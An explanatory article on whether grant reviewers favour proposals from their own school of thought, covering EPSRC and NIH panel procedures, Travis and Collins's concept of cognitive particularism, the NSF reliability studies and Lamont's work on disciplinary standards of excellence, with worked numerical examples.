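# Do Peer Reviewers Favour Work Like Their Own? Cognitive Particularism on Funding Panels

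## What does it mean for a reviewer to favour work like their own?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work to help journals choose papers and public funders choose research proposals. The reviewers are usually specialists in or near the applicant's field, because few other people can tell a good proposal from a poor one, and they have their own preferred methods, theories and problems. Cognitive particularism is the tendency of reviewers to favour proposals because they share the reviewer's own school, methods or view of what matters. A school is a group of researchers within a field who share assumptions about which questions and methods are good. The sociologists Travis and Collins introduced the idea of cognitive particularism in 1991 after observing British grant committees, and argued that it matters more to the direction of science than the better-known favouritism among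 friends and colleagues.

### How a grant panel works

Large public funders follow broadly similar steps. Specialists write reports and score proposals, a panel meets, and the top-ranked proposals are funded. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funder, first sends a proposal to outside experts, some of whom the applicant has nominated. According to EPSRC's *Introduction to reviewing proposals*, the proposal goes to a panel if at least two of these experts give highly supportive comments, and the applicant has 14 days to respond to the reports. A panel usually considers 40 to 50 proposals per meeting, according to EPSRC's *How often prioritisation panels meet*.

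EPSRC's *Role of panel meetings in peer review* describes the next stage, in which a panel of about ten academics and industrialists meets to discuss the proposals. Three members, the "introducers", take charge of each proposal. Two or three days before the meeting, members send in provisional grades from 1 to 10 (best), and the council averages the introducers' three grades to set the order of discussion. Where the grades differ widely, the council uses the higher one. Grades of 9, 5 and 5 average 6.3, but the proposal would be placed with those graded 9, so one enthusiastic introducer can move it well up the order before the discussion starts.

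At the meeting the first introducer summarises the experts' reports and the applicant's reply, and the other two say where they differ. The council instructs the panel not to review the proposal afresh. Other members comment and the panel agrees a grade. At the end it goes over the whole ranking, separates ties and marks a line below which it thinks funding inappropriate. According to EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal*, a programme manager then takes the ranked list and decides how many proposals the available money will support. A proposal above the panel's line can still go unfunded, and near the budget cutoff one grade can decide whether it is funded.

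At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, the same people write the reports and score the proposals. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members of a panel currently write critiques of a proposal and score it from 1 (the best) to 9, and the panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half. To clear a backlog, NIH has temporarily cut that share to about a third. The middle third of applications are now labelled "competitive but not discussed", and NIH may still fund them, according to its *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). NIH's *Study Section Chair’s Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) allows about 15 minutes for each proposal discussed. Members with a conflict of interest leave, the three assigned reviewers state their scores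 and speak for a few minutes each, and an open discussion follows, which aims for clarity and explicitly not consensus. Then every member of the panel scores the proposal, including those who wrote nothing on it, and the average becomes the final score. Members without an assignment probably rely heavily on what the three assigned reviewers have just said.

The American cut-off has become less strict. NIH's institutes used to set paylines, score thresholds that decided most awards, but stopped relying on them under a strategy announced in November 2025 (NIH, 2025). In August 2026 the agency also asked for comment on a plan to report only three broad categories and keep the exact score private. Reviewers would still produce that score, which would determine each proposal's category.

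### Universalism and particularism

Reviewers' favouritism is usually judged against the norm of universalism, which the American sociologist Robert Merton defined in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Under this norm, scientific claims must face "preestablished impersonal criteria", whoever makes them. Merton named two such criteria, agreement with observation and agreement with knowledge that others have already confirmed. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities are irrelevant. Particularism is the opposite, judgement that depends on some particular tie or trait. Merton's examples came from politics and war. He wrote that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia invented by a chemist of Jewish descent. He knew that scientists break the norm, and recalled how scholars on both sides in 1914 had denounced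 the enemy's science. But he argued that such conduct looks shameful only to people who already accept universalism, while nationalists see it as patriotism.

Merton wrote about claims to knowledge, and a grant proposal makes few of those. It has no results yet, so a panel has to guess whether the work will succeed and whether the answer would be worth having. In a footnote added some years later, Merton distinguished the choice of problems from the tests of whether a claim is true, which Soviet writers had conflated. He took it as long established that a scientist's culture may well influence which problems he chooses, but held that the tests of truth are not a matter of taste. Much of a funding panel's work is choosing among problems. Merton's norm of universalism clearly rules out favouring a friend, since he also required that scientific careers be open to talent and a grant can make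 a career, but it is much less clear about favouring a problem or a way of approaching it.

This is why the two sorts of particularism need separate names. Institutional particularism, popularly called old-boyism or cronyism, means favouring applicants because of a shared employer, shared training or friendship. *Beyond blind faith* (2006), a study of panels that judge interdisciplinary work, quotes Travis and Collins's list of such influences: "politics, friendship networks, or common institutional positions". Cognitive particularism means favouring work like one's own, which a reviewer can do without knowing the applicant.

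Suppose an ecologist, Ruth Hale, runs long experiments in forests and distrusts computer simulation. On a panel, she reads two proposals that her colleagues would both grade 6. One comes from a former student of hers who wants to build a simulation, and she grades it 8 because she would like him to keep his job. The other comes from a stranger at a university she has never visited, who plans a ten-year forest experiment much like her own. Hale grades that 8 as well, because to her this is what good ecology looks like. Favouring the student is institutional particularism, and favouring the stranger is cognitive particularism. If the funder removed the names from both proposals and Hale did not guess them, the student would lose his two extra points but the stranger would keep hers.

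Rules on conflicts of interest deal almost entirely with cases like the student's. NIH bars reviewers from discussing a proposal if they work at the same institution as a leading applicant, have collaborated with one in the past three years, or have had a trainee or adviser relationship with one in the past ten. The same guidance lists "Working in the same scientific area" among what generally does not count as a conflict. An older NIH page, *COI Information*, allowed that longstanding scientific differences with an applicant might amount to a conflict, but did not address scientific agreement.

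### Four reasons for an uneven score

If reviewers score work like their own higher or lower than other work, the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause. At least four causes are plausible.

Reviewers may apply the criteria of their own field. In *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, a HuffPost extract from her book on American funding panels, the sociologist Michèle Lamont writes that members of different disciplines define quality differently. Hale marks a simulation down for its lack of field data, and a modeller might mark her forest experiment down for its lack of theory. Both would truthfully say that they apply the same standard to everyone.

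They may also simply know more about it. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, call this information asymmetry, and they expect it to matter most when reviewers must predict future work, as grant panels do. Hale knows which forest plots flood and which measurements fail in the third year. Her knowledge can push a score in either direction, and a small calculation shows the trace it leaves. Write the score as

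score = m + w(q − m) + b

where m is the average quality of all proposals, q is the quality of this one, w (from 0 to 1) is how much of the difference the reviewer can detect, and b is any bonus the reviewer adds for resemblance. Let m be 5, and set b to zero. An expert with w = 0.8 gives a strong proposal (q = 8) a score of 7.4 and a weak one (q = 2) a score of 2.6. An outsider with w = 0.3 gives them 5.9 and 4.1. Both reviewers average 5, so neither is more generous than the other, but with a cut-off at 7 only the expert's strong proposal wins money. A higher success rate for work near the reviewer is thus no proof of favour. A bonus of one point would show up differently: the expert's scores would become 8.4 and 3.6, and their average would rise to 6. That comparison of averages holds only if the nearby proposals are no better on the whole than the distant ones, which is hard to establish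 from scores alone.

Self-interest is another possible cause. If a line of research prospers, the people already in it gain citations, jobs for their students and sympathetic readers for their next papers. But a reviewer can also be in competition with people who do similar work. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* (2025), a review of how that field's journals assess manuscripts, gives the example of a reviewer who plans to publish on the same topic and so has a reason to be harsh.

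The remaining cause is what sociologists call homophily, the tendency to like what resembles oneself. Here it means liking research that resembles one's own. A reviewer may find a proposal exciting because it addresses the question she would have asked, even if she has no criterion in mind and nothing to gain. In practice, homophily is hard to tell from a sincere standard, even for the reviewer, because people readily find good reasons for what they already enjoy.

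Which of these count as bias depends on what an unbiased review would look like. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bias in peer review* that the notion of bias assumes an ideal, and writers on the subject have held different ones. For some, the ideal is a single correct score. Teplitskiy and colleagues reason that if a manuscript has one true assessment, reviewers who systematically overshoot or undershoot it are biased, whatever their motives. On that view, field criteria, self-interest and liking can all produce bias, and superior knowledge reduces it. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* likewise counts it as an "ideological bias" when reviewers favour authors whose assumptions and findings agree with their own. It also mentions a "bend over backwards bias", in which reviewers overcorrect and treat the people closest to them too severely.

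Others start from fairness between disciplines. *Fairness as Appropriateness*, a study of fellowship panels in the social sciences and humanities, describes an ideal in which panelists judge each proposal by the standards that suit its own field. By that ideal, Hale's criteria are right for the forest experiment and wrong for the simulation, and her fault, if she has one, is applying them to the simulation.

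Most conflict-of-interest rules rest on a narrower view, that only the reviewer's gains and relationships matter. Sincerely holding a standard is not a conflict of interest. A reviewer who does so can defend the standard openly in the meeting and would accept it for her own proposals, so it would be unjust to treat her like someone who rewards a friend. Even so, two equally honest reviewers from different schools can give the same proposal very different grades, and the applicant's chances then depend on which of them the funder happened to invite. A panel can be skewed without any member having done wrong, and sending members out of the room does little to correct this. Teplitskiy and colleagues match the remedies to the causes: recusal or training for nepotism, separate scoring of technical and softer criteria where tastes differ, and reviewers from several schools where the disagreement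 is about how to do science.

### Three kinds of closeness

"Work like their own" can mean that a proposal is close to a reviewer in topic, in school and method, or through personal ties, and a proposal that is close in one of these ways is often distant in another. Neuroscientists, for example, disagree about whether to study single neurons or whole networks, and about how far findings in mice apply to people. Two neuroscientists who work on the same circuit in the same animal may belong to opposed schools, even though the intellectual distance between them (how far a proposal's subject lies from a reviewer's own work) is very small. Hale and her former student know each other well but disagree about method.

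Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, sorts the influences on a review into attributes of the submission, attributes of the author, the composition and expertise of the reviewers, and features of the review system. In those terms, personal closeness is a match between reviewer and author, while closeness of topic or school of thought is a match between reviewer and submission. An experiment that hides authors' names can reduce the influence of personal closeness, but it doesn't change how closely the submission matches the reviewer's own work.

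Most studies cannot measure a school of thought directly, so they use something countable. Teplitskiy and colleagues list several such measures from earlier work. Studies of Swedish medical fellowships and Korean grants recorded whether reviewer and applicant shared an employer. A study of promotions in Italian universities added past co-authorship, and one of NIH panels counted how many panel members had cited the applicant. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted the steps between reviewer and author in a co-author network. A shared employer mostly indicates personal ties, since a university contains many schools of thought. Citation is a closer measure of topic, though researchers also cite rivals they mean to refute. Co-authorship mixes all three, because people tend to write with colleagues who work on the same things in the same way. Reviewers could therefore be stricter with work on their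 own topic and kinder to work from their own school, so studies using different measures could reach opposite results and both be right.

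## What did Travis and Collins conclude from watching British grant committees?

Travis and Collins joined a debate that had begun in the United States. In the mid-1970s, critics told Congressional hearings that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research, awarded grants unfairly. The NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine its review system, and the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole led the work.

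### Little favouritism, much disagreement

The Coles and their colleague Leonard Rubin interviewed seventy people, from programme directors to scientists who reviewed by post, and analysed about 1,200 proposals that the NSF had considered in 1975. Garfield summarises their findings in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*. Reviewers' ratings correlated closely with funding decisions. Whether applicants were young or old, or had a strong or weak record of past work, made little difference to whether the NSF funded them. Reviewers at high-status universities were no kinder to proposals from prestigious institutions than to the rest. Cole, Rubin and Cole (1977), in *Peer Review and the Support of Science*, concluded that the evidence did not support the critics.

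These findings are evidence against the idea that elite universities favour each other. We can learn less from them about friendship, since two friends can work at universities of very different rank, and almost nothing about cognitive particularism, because age, rank and publication record do not show whether reviewer and applicant belong to the same school of thought.

The Coles and the statistician Gary Simon then had new reviewers judge old proposals, in a study described by Harnad (1985) in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. The NSF supplied 150 proposals, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The Academy sent them to new reviewers, on average nearly four per proposal. For each programme, the Coles and Simon ranked the 50 proposals by the old ratings and again by the new ones. They counted a "reversal" whenever a proposal fell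 in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About a quarter of the proposals were reversed. Chance alone would have reversed half, so the Coles and Simon attributed a proposal's fate in roughly equal parts to the merits of the project and its author and to the "luck of the reviewer draw".

Physicists disagreed as much as social scientists did. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that the reliability of NSF ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between reviewers) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.18 in chemical dynamics and 0.37 in economics.

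Harnad thought that the Coles and Simon had made an ordinary correlation look dramatic. The old and new ratings correlated at a respectable 0.60 to 0.66, and many proposals near the middle of a ranking will cross the midpoint after a small change in score. The sample also held equal numbers of funded and rejected proposals, whereas the NSF had funded only about 36 to 41 per cent of new proposals in those programmes in 1975. More reviewers per proposal would also bring the two rankings closer together. These objections weaken the figure of 25 per cent but do not remove the disagreement among reviewers, and Harnad did not want to remove it. He pointed out that programme directors tended to consult extra reviewers when the first few disagreed, which suggests that they treated disagreement as information.

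Jonathan Cole, whom Garfield quotes, thought that most of the disagreement among reviewers had rational grounds. He listed the quality of the applicant's past work, the priority a reviewer gives to the subject, and the reviewer's opinion of the methods. In a comment on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, Stephen Cole argued that agreement is low because scientists at the frontier of every field have little consensus yet, not because reviewers are biased. He thought funders would inevitably reject many worthwhile proposals and fund some poor ones.

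Both explanations leave room for cognitive particularism, though neither brother used the term. Schools differ in their priorities and their opinions of methods. If reviewers divide along school lines, part of the luck of the draw is which school the reviewers come from. Nor could the second set of reviewers have revealed a preference that most of the field shared. Harnad notes that the old and new reviewers apparently came from the same population. If two-thirds of that population belonged to one school, both sets would probably have favoured it, and this shared preference would have made the two rankings agree more.

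### Mitroff and Chubin's reply

Mitroff and Chubin (1979), in *Peer Review at the NSF*, had already objected that the Coles ignored the reviewers' own ways of thinking in their first results. The nine variables in the Coles' analysis left 89 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained, and Mitroff and Chubin inferred that other factors must be at work. This is a weak argument for any particular factor, because an applicant's age and university would also explain little in a perfectly fair system, where the quality of the proposals would explain most of the variation.

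Their other objections are better. Evidence that scientists whose colleagues rate them highly get most of the money does not explain why the colleagues rate them highly. Reviewers also tend to agree about the best and worst proposals, so any favouritism should affect mainly those in between, where an applicant's employer or doctoral university can sway a close decision. A statistic for the whole range of proposals can hide that effect. But Mitroff and Chubin finished their article before the Coles' full report came out, so they could not respond to its details.

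Mitroff and Chubin wanted researchers to measure reviewers' "cognitive style". They borrowed a distinction between high differentiators, who notice fine differences between people and treat each person as a special case, and low differentiators, who see people as much alike. A low differentiator would tend to think an applicant's personal characteristics irrelevant. Mitroff and Chubin suggested identifying reviewers of each kind, giving both groups the same proposals and comparing the ratings. Until somebody did this, they argued, nobody could rule out that the reviewer's character affects the decision.

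They also drew on Mitroff's earlier interviews with scientists who worked on the Apollo moon missions. Nearly all of them doubted the usual picture of the scientist as a neutral observer, and most thought scientists should be partisans for their own theories, because otherwise a good theory might be abandoned too early. A reviewer who thinks this way has no reason to be ashamed of favouring her own school.

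Comparing high with low differentiators would miss cognitive particularism, though, because a tendency to make fine distinctions is a trait of the reviewer alone, while cognitive particularism means that the same reviewer favours one school over another. Mitroff and Chubin's broader call to measure the styles of applicants as well as reviewers comes closer to detecting this bias, since finding a match requires data on both.

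### Why a school matters more than a university

Travis and Collins sat in on grant-awarding committees of the Science and Engineering Research Council, then the main British public funder of the natural sciences and engineering. The abstract of their 1991 article gives their argument, and later researchers have quoted and summarised some of their observations.

Travis and Collins complain in their abstract that the debate had dwelt on the less interesting side of peer review. They argue that old-boyism, as people usually understood it, would have little effect on the overall direction of science, and that cognitive particularism was more important. Wang and Sandström (2014), in *Defining the Role of Cognitive Distance in the Peer Review Process*, quote Travis and Collins's explanation that cognitive particularism depends on "cognitive boundaries within and between scientific specialties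 and disciplines". Favouring a school of thought moves money between ideas, but a favoured university may house people on both sides of such a boundary, so favouring it may only move money between people.

An invented example shows how cronyism can leave the balance between schools of thought unchanged. Suppose a funder receives 80 equally good proposals, 40 from school A and 40 from school B, and can pay for 20. Without favouritism, each school can expect 10 grants. Now suppose one university submitted 10 of the proposals, five from each school, and the panel funds all 10 because it favours that university. This is gross cronyism, since the university could have expected only 2.5 grants on merit. The other 10 grants go to the remaining 70 proposals, 35 from each school, so each school can expect five of them. Each school's expected total is still 10.

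Now remove the favoured university and give every reviewer an own-school bonus, b, which is the number of points that a reviewer adds to any proposal from her own school. Let b be 0.5. The panel has n = 10 members, and k = 7 of them come from A. A proposal from A collects the bonus from seven reviewers in ten, which raises its average score by 0.35. A proposal from B collects it from three and gains 0.15. The difference is the panel tilt, the gap in average score between two equally good schools that results from who sits on the panel:

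panel tilt = b × k/n − b × (n − k)/n = b(2k/n − 1) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Even a fifth of a point can shift grants from one school to the other. How many depends on how widely scores vary, since equally good proposals get different scores when reviewers disagree. Suppose the panel's average scores within each school are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the cut-off lets 20 proposals through, about 31 per cent of A's proposals and 19 per cent of B's clear it, for an expected split of 12.5 grants to 7.5.

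| Reviewers from A (of 10) | Own-school bonus | Panel tilt | Standard deviation of scores | Expected grants, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 to 10 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.5 to 7.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 11.3 to 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.9 to 4.1 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 to 12.5 |

With five reviewers from each school, the tilt is zero, even though each reviewer is as partial as before. The more the reviewers disagree for other reasons, the less the tilt matters, because chance decides more of the grants. If reviewers are harder on their own school than on others, which later studies suggest is a real possibility, the bonus is negative and the school with a majority on the panel is at a disadvantage.

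In the example, cronyism does more harm to individual applicants, because it moves 7.5 expected grants to the favoured university, while the tilt moves only 2.5 from B to A. But Travis and Collins's claim is about the direction of science, which the tilt affects more than cronyism.

The claim assumes that the favoured university is neutral between the schools. Suppose instead that eight of its 10 proposals came from A and two from B. If the panel again funded all 10, the expected split would be about 12.6 to 7.4, almost the same as under the panel tilt. Departments often lean towards one school, and so do circles of friends. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of biomedical publications in which a similar taste in methods was the best predictor of who collaborates with whom. Where personal ties and schools overlap that much, old-boyism does push science towards one school.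 Even then, removing the friends would not remove the tilt, because strangers also give a bonus to work from their own school.

Reviewers' preferences also change the direction of science only if one school dominates the reviewer pool or the same people sit on the panel for years. If a funder drew ten reviewers at random from a pool split equally between two schools, about one panel in three would have seven or more members from the same school. That would hurt the other school's applicants that year, but over many panels the majorities would cancel out and neither school would gain. Wang and Sandström think that standing grant committees are vulnerable to a lasting effect. A journal editor can look for suitable reviewers for each manuscript, whereas a committee of six or seven serves for longer and cannot have a member from every tradition in a field that has many.

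### What the committees said about camps

Teplitskiy and colleagues describe some of what Travis and Collins saw when committees discussed physics proposals. Committee members thought it essential to know which camp a referee belonged to before judging the referee's report. One member said of the referees' reports, "It's a club", and added that it "doesn't move with the times much". On another occasion, when all the reports on a proposal had come from one camp, a member said that the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked the organisers to get more reports.

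These scenes support the idea that schools affect reviews, and they come from physics, where an outsider might least expect rival schools. People who knew the field took it for granted that a referee's camp would influence the report. But the scenes also show a committee correcting for the effect. The member who asked for more reports was trying to cancel a bonus that he or she believed the referees had added. If committees often do this, a strong preference among referees may have only a weak influence on the grants. The correction can itself be biased, because a member who complains that a club does not move with the times probably has a view about where the field is going, and may well belong to a rival camp.

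An observer in the room can see when a panel rejects a proposal because it has stopped believing the glowing reports, whereas a researcher with only the scores and outcomes might think the panel was hostile. Such access is rare because funders keep panel meetings confidential. *Beyond blind faith* had to rely mostly on interviews held soon after the meetings.

Watching a committee does not show how often the preference operates or how large it is. Wang and Sandström criticise the 1991 study for not saying how widespread the favouritism was or how much damage it did. A few striking exchanges could come from a committee that spends most of its time on other things. An observer can also miss a preference that nobody mentions. If every member belongs to the same camp, nobody is likely to bring camps up, so bias may be hardest to observe in the most lopsided committees.

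The proposal that pleased the mutual admiration society may also have deserved the praise. The committee's remarks are evidence of what its members believed about the referees, not of what the referees did. Travis and Collins's comparison of the two kinds of particularism therefore rests mainly on their reasoning about direction. Their observations establish that the phenomenon exists and that committee members knew about it.

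Measuring the own-school bonus, b, requires reviewers from both schools to score the same proposals. Suppose that on A's proposals the A reviewers average 6.5 and the B reviewers 6.2, a gap of 0.3. On B's proposals the A reviewers average 5.8 and the B reviewers 6.5, a gap of −0.7. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives 1.0, which is twice the bonus, so b is 0.5. The subtraction cancels out the quality of the proposals, since both groups read the same ones, and any general severity in one group. It cannot distinguish reviewers who dislike the other school from reviewers who sincerely apply their own school's standards.

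## How do reviewers from different disciplines define excellence?

Two groups of reviewers may disagree because each sincerely applies its own school's standards. The sociologists Michèle Lamont, Grégoire Mallard and Joshua Guetzkow interviewed people who award American fellowships in the humanities and social sciences to find out what those standards are. Lamont (2009), in *How Professors Think*, used the interviews to compare how six disciplines recognise good work. The figures come mainly from two articles that the three wrote together.

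### Twelve panels and 81 interviews

The sociologists studied 12 panels in five competitions over two years. Two competitions supported doctoral students, one for field research and the other for work in women's studies. A third funded humanities scholars from assistant to full professor, a fourth brought recent PhDs into a society of fellows at a leading university, and the fifth belonged to a social science foundation that the sociologists do not name. All five used panels with members from several disciplines.

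The interviews lasted about 90 minutes each, and the sociologists tried to hold them within days of a panel's decision. Of the 81 interviews, 66 were with 49 panelists, 17 of whom served in both years and were interviewed twice. The other 15 were with panel chairs and programme officers, the funders' staff who run the panels. The sociologists asked panelists what they had admired in the best proposals and disliked in the worst, how some highly ranked proposals had lost out, and how their own standards differed from those of the rest of the panel.

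The work rests mainly on interviews because funders keep panel meetings confidential. The sociologists observed only three panels. They had also arranged to study single-discipline panels at the NSF, but its General Counsel's office refused access, citing the Privacy Act. This left a gap, because those panels are where reviewers from rival schools of thought within a discipline are most likely to meet.

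In *Fairness as Appropriateness*, Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow defend their use of interviews by arguing that an observer's notes are also a reconstruction. Interviews are a good way to learn what a reviewer admires, but they are weaker evidence of what a reviewer did, because everyone on a panel knows which reasons sound respectable. For the meetings they observed, the sociologists found a "remarkable continuity" between the criteria panelists used there and those they gave in phone interviews, but they published no figures for the overlap.

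The interviews also concern only the final stage of selection. At the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the funders, two scholars from the applicant's general field first read each proposal, and their scores eliminate about half. Panels of five or six people then each receive about 60 of the remaining proposals. If the early readers favoured their own school, the proposals they rejected never reached the people the sociologists interviewed.

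Reviewers had plenty of room to apply their own standards. The Council asked its panels to consider a proposal's quality and clarity, its significance, the plan of work and the chances of finishing it, but did not say how much each should count. It also did not define these criteria, so two reviewers could both follow the guidelines and mean quite different things by "significance". Few panelists knew the guidelines well.

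### Four ways to praise a proposal

To describe those differences, Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow sorted every statement that panelists made about theory or method into four epistemological styles, which are reviewers' preferences for certain ways of building theory and proving claims. They drew the four categories from the interviews. After they settled the scheme, one person coded each transcript and another checked the coding.

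The styles differ on what counts as a good reason for doing a piece of research and on method. Some reviewers accept only intellectual reasons, while others welcome personal, political or practical ones. On method, some want the researcher to preserve the detail and complexity of a case, while others want it simplified so that the result applies elsewhere.

| Style | Reasons for the research that it praises | Method that it praises |
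|---|---|---|
| Constructivist | Personal, political or social, with the researcher's own position made explicit | Attention to detail and complexity |
| Comprehensive | Intellectual, informed by theory | Attention to detail and complexity |
| Positivist | Intellectual: solving a theoretical puzzle, disproving a theory | Testing rival hypotheses, with results that generalise |
| Utilitarian | Practical: solving a problem in the real world | Testing rival hypotheses, with results that generalise |

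Constructivist reviewers think researchers shape what they study and should write about how they do so. One English scholar objected that a proposal was "very much about women, but doesn't seem very concerned with them". She wanted the applicant to think about what kind of women they were, what class they belonged to, and where and when they lived. Critics of this style find it self-indulgent and think its researchers are more interested in themselves than in their subject.

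The comprehensive style is named after the sociologist Max Weber's idea of *Verstehen*, or understanding. Reviewers who use it value the same closeness to the case, but an applicant's identity or politics doesn't sway them. They like theory to inform a project without driving it. A historian said the one proposal he actively disliked came from somebody "who really had nothing except the theory".

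Positivist reviewers think a project should test a claim that could turn out to be false. They welcome case studies that can help decide between competing theories. A political scientist who had read many proposals about single cases wanted "a clear sense of what it was this was a case of". He also looked for applicants who had worked out what evidence would prove them wrong.

Utilitarian reviewers, like positivists, value testing, but they also ask what the results would be useful for. Another political scientist gave his highest ratings to "interesting, comparative work that's relevant to the real world". He liked applicants to explain what their findings would mean for policymakers.

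### Which reviewers use which style

The sociologists then counted the panelists who used each style at least once. Some panelists used more than one, so the columns add up to more than the number of people.

| Style | Humanities (14 panelists) | History (14) | Social sciences (21) | All (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 12 | 11 | 15 | 38 |
| Positivist | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Constructivist | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
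| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The comprehensive style was the most common, used by 78 per cent of all panelists. Use of the positivist style differed most between disciplines, with just over half of the social scientists using it and none of the humanists. (The article gives 57 per cent for the social scientists, but 11 out of 21 is 52 per cent.) Thirty-one of the 49 panelists used a single style, which for 24 of them was the comprehensive one. Those who combined styles used ones that are adjacent in the scheme, such as the comprehensive and the positivist, which involve the same view of reasons but different views of method.

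These counts show whether a panelist ever used a style, not how strongly he or she held to it. They may also overstate how common the comprehensive style is among academics, since earlier researchers found that positivism dominates the social sciences. But those researchers had not studied multidisciplinary panels, for which officers look for people who can judge several kinds of work. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow disclose that their own article is in the comprehensive style, and they invite readers with other styles, who might have drawn the categories differently, to propose their own.

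A reviewer's discipline does not determine their style. Interviews with only six political scientists supplied examples of three styles. One of the six said that being asked for an "analytic puzzle" drove him crazy, although positivist reviewers look for such a puzzle in a case study. Cognitive particularism requires this kind of division, in which schools within a discipline have different ideas of a good proposal. Inviting a political scientist onto a panel therefore does not settle which of these standards will be applied. Women on the panels were also much more likely than men to favour the constructivist style.

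The mix of styles also varied between competitions. In one, three of the four panelists used the constructivist style and one used the comprehensive. In another, five of the eight used the positivist style and none used the constructivist. Within each competition the mix hardly changed from one year to the next, even though more than a third of the panelists were usually replaced. Travis and Collins's claim about the direction of science depends on a lasting imbalance like this. But the pattern was observed over only two years, and applicants can partly protect themselves by choosing the competition that suits them.

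### One proposal, two grades

An invented example illustrates how much a style can matter. Amina Diallo, a doctoral student, wants to live for a year in two fishing villages and record how families settle their debts after the catch collapses. Peter Lang wants to survey 200 villages to test whether families repay sooner where there is a fishing cooperative.

Suppose a comprehensive reviewer and a positivist reviewer agree about the two projects and give each strength and weakness the same mark out of 10. Each reviewer then averages the two marks that matter to their style. Both include the mark for the intellectual reasons for the project. The comprehensive reviewer's second mark is for attention to complexity, and the positivist's is for testing a general claim.

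| Proposal | Intellectual reasons | Attention to complexity | Test of a general claim | Comprehensive grade | Positivist grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diallo's village study | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Lang's survey | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8.5 |

Comprehensive reviewers would grade Diallo above Lang, and positivists would grade Lang above Diallo by the same margin. On a panel of four comprehensive reviewers and one positivist, Diallo's average grade is 8.0 and Lang's is 6.5. With two comprehensive reviewers and three positivists, Diallo's average falls to 7.0 and Lang's rises to 7.5.

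Unlike the other two, a constructivist reviewer would consider how Diallo's background affects her research. If her grandmother had sold fish in one of the villages and Diallo wrote a page about how this affects what people tell her, the constructivist would probably raise her grade. The comprehensive reviewer might consider the page a waste of space.

The reviewers agree on the facts, and neither adds points for work that resembles their own. Their grades differ only because they choose to count different things. Comparing the grades would still show a large own-school bonus of 2.5 points.

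Lamont and Guetzkow (2016), in *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels*, list cognitive particularism among the "intrinsic biases" of peer review, but they decline to sort evaluations into biased and unbiased. They argue that reviewers' professional perspectives necessarily shape how they understand a proposal. This view is fair to the two reviewers, but it does not help Lang on a panel with a comprehensive majority. In practice the gap should be smaller than in the example, because many panelists say they judge a proposal by the standards of its own field.

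### How far disciplines agree within themselves

Disciplines also differ over whether excellence is objective. In the HuffPost extract from her book, Lamont writes that economists generally think it is in the proposal, where any competent reader should be able to find it, whereas English scholars think it is in the eye of the beholder. When two readers disagree, an economist who holds this view will tend to conclude that one of them is mistaken, while an English scholar can accept that neither is wrong.

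Of the six disciplines that Lamont compares, history and economics have the most internal agreement about what counts as excellent. Historians share a sense of good craftsmanship. An academic quoted in History News Network's *How Do Historians Think?* attributed their agreement to their grounding in evidence, which gives them a clearer idea of what is new in a project. The same academic considered theory useful but not paramount. Economists share a mathematical way of working. A historian and an economist can therefore each join a panel confident that standards are clear, then find the other's standards useless for their own purposes.

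The other four disciplines lack this kind of agreement or have trouble getting other disciplines to accept it. English scholars described a "legitimation crisis" in their field. Political scientists see their field as divided, and Lamont mentions the strain caused by the rise of rational choice theory, which models people as calculating how best to reach their goals. Anthropologists are preoccupied with what counts as anthropology.

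Philosophers claim that only they can judge philosophy. In an interview quoted in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009), Lamont said that programme officers regard philosophy as a "problem discipline" for this reason. She suggested that philosophers might think this way because analytic philosophy, with its stress on logic and rigour, dominates the field. They may have a point, since outsiders can easily miss a flaw in a technical argument. But if a panel accepts the claim, a single philosopher decides what counts as good philosophy, and the other panellists can't tell whether that judgement reflects the whole discipline or one school within it.

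These portraits rest on limited evidence. The 49 panelists included 14 historians and seven English scholars, but only two economists and two philosophers. Lamont also draws on common views among academics about their own and other fields, which may be partly stereotypes. Members of a discipline can overestimate how much they agree. Economics supposedly has one of the strongest consensuses of any field. The NSF's economics reviewers did agree more than its reviewers in chemical dynamics, but they were still far from unanimous.

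Agreement within a discipline doesn't protect an applicant from cognitive particularism either. A proposal from a minority school has some chance of meeting a sympathetic reviewer in a divided field, but may have none where nearly everyone shares one approach. In economics, heterodox economists reject the mainstream approach. Hylmo (2018), in *Disciplined reasoning*, set out to explain how that approach remains stable, using interviews with Swedish economists and 25 years of expert reports on candidates for professorships.

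### What counts as original

Nearly all reviewers care about originality, so it is a good test of whether they mean the same thing by the same word. In *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?*, Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004) counted 240 references to originality in the same interviews, more than to any other criterion. Clarity came next with 212, and feasibility had 103. Only one of the five programmes mentioned originality in its guidelines.

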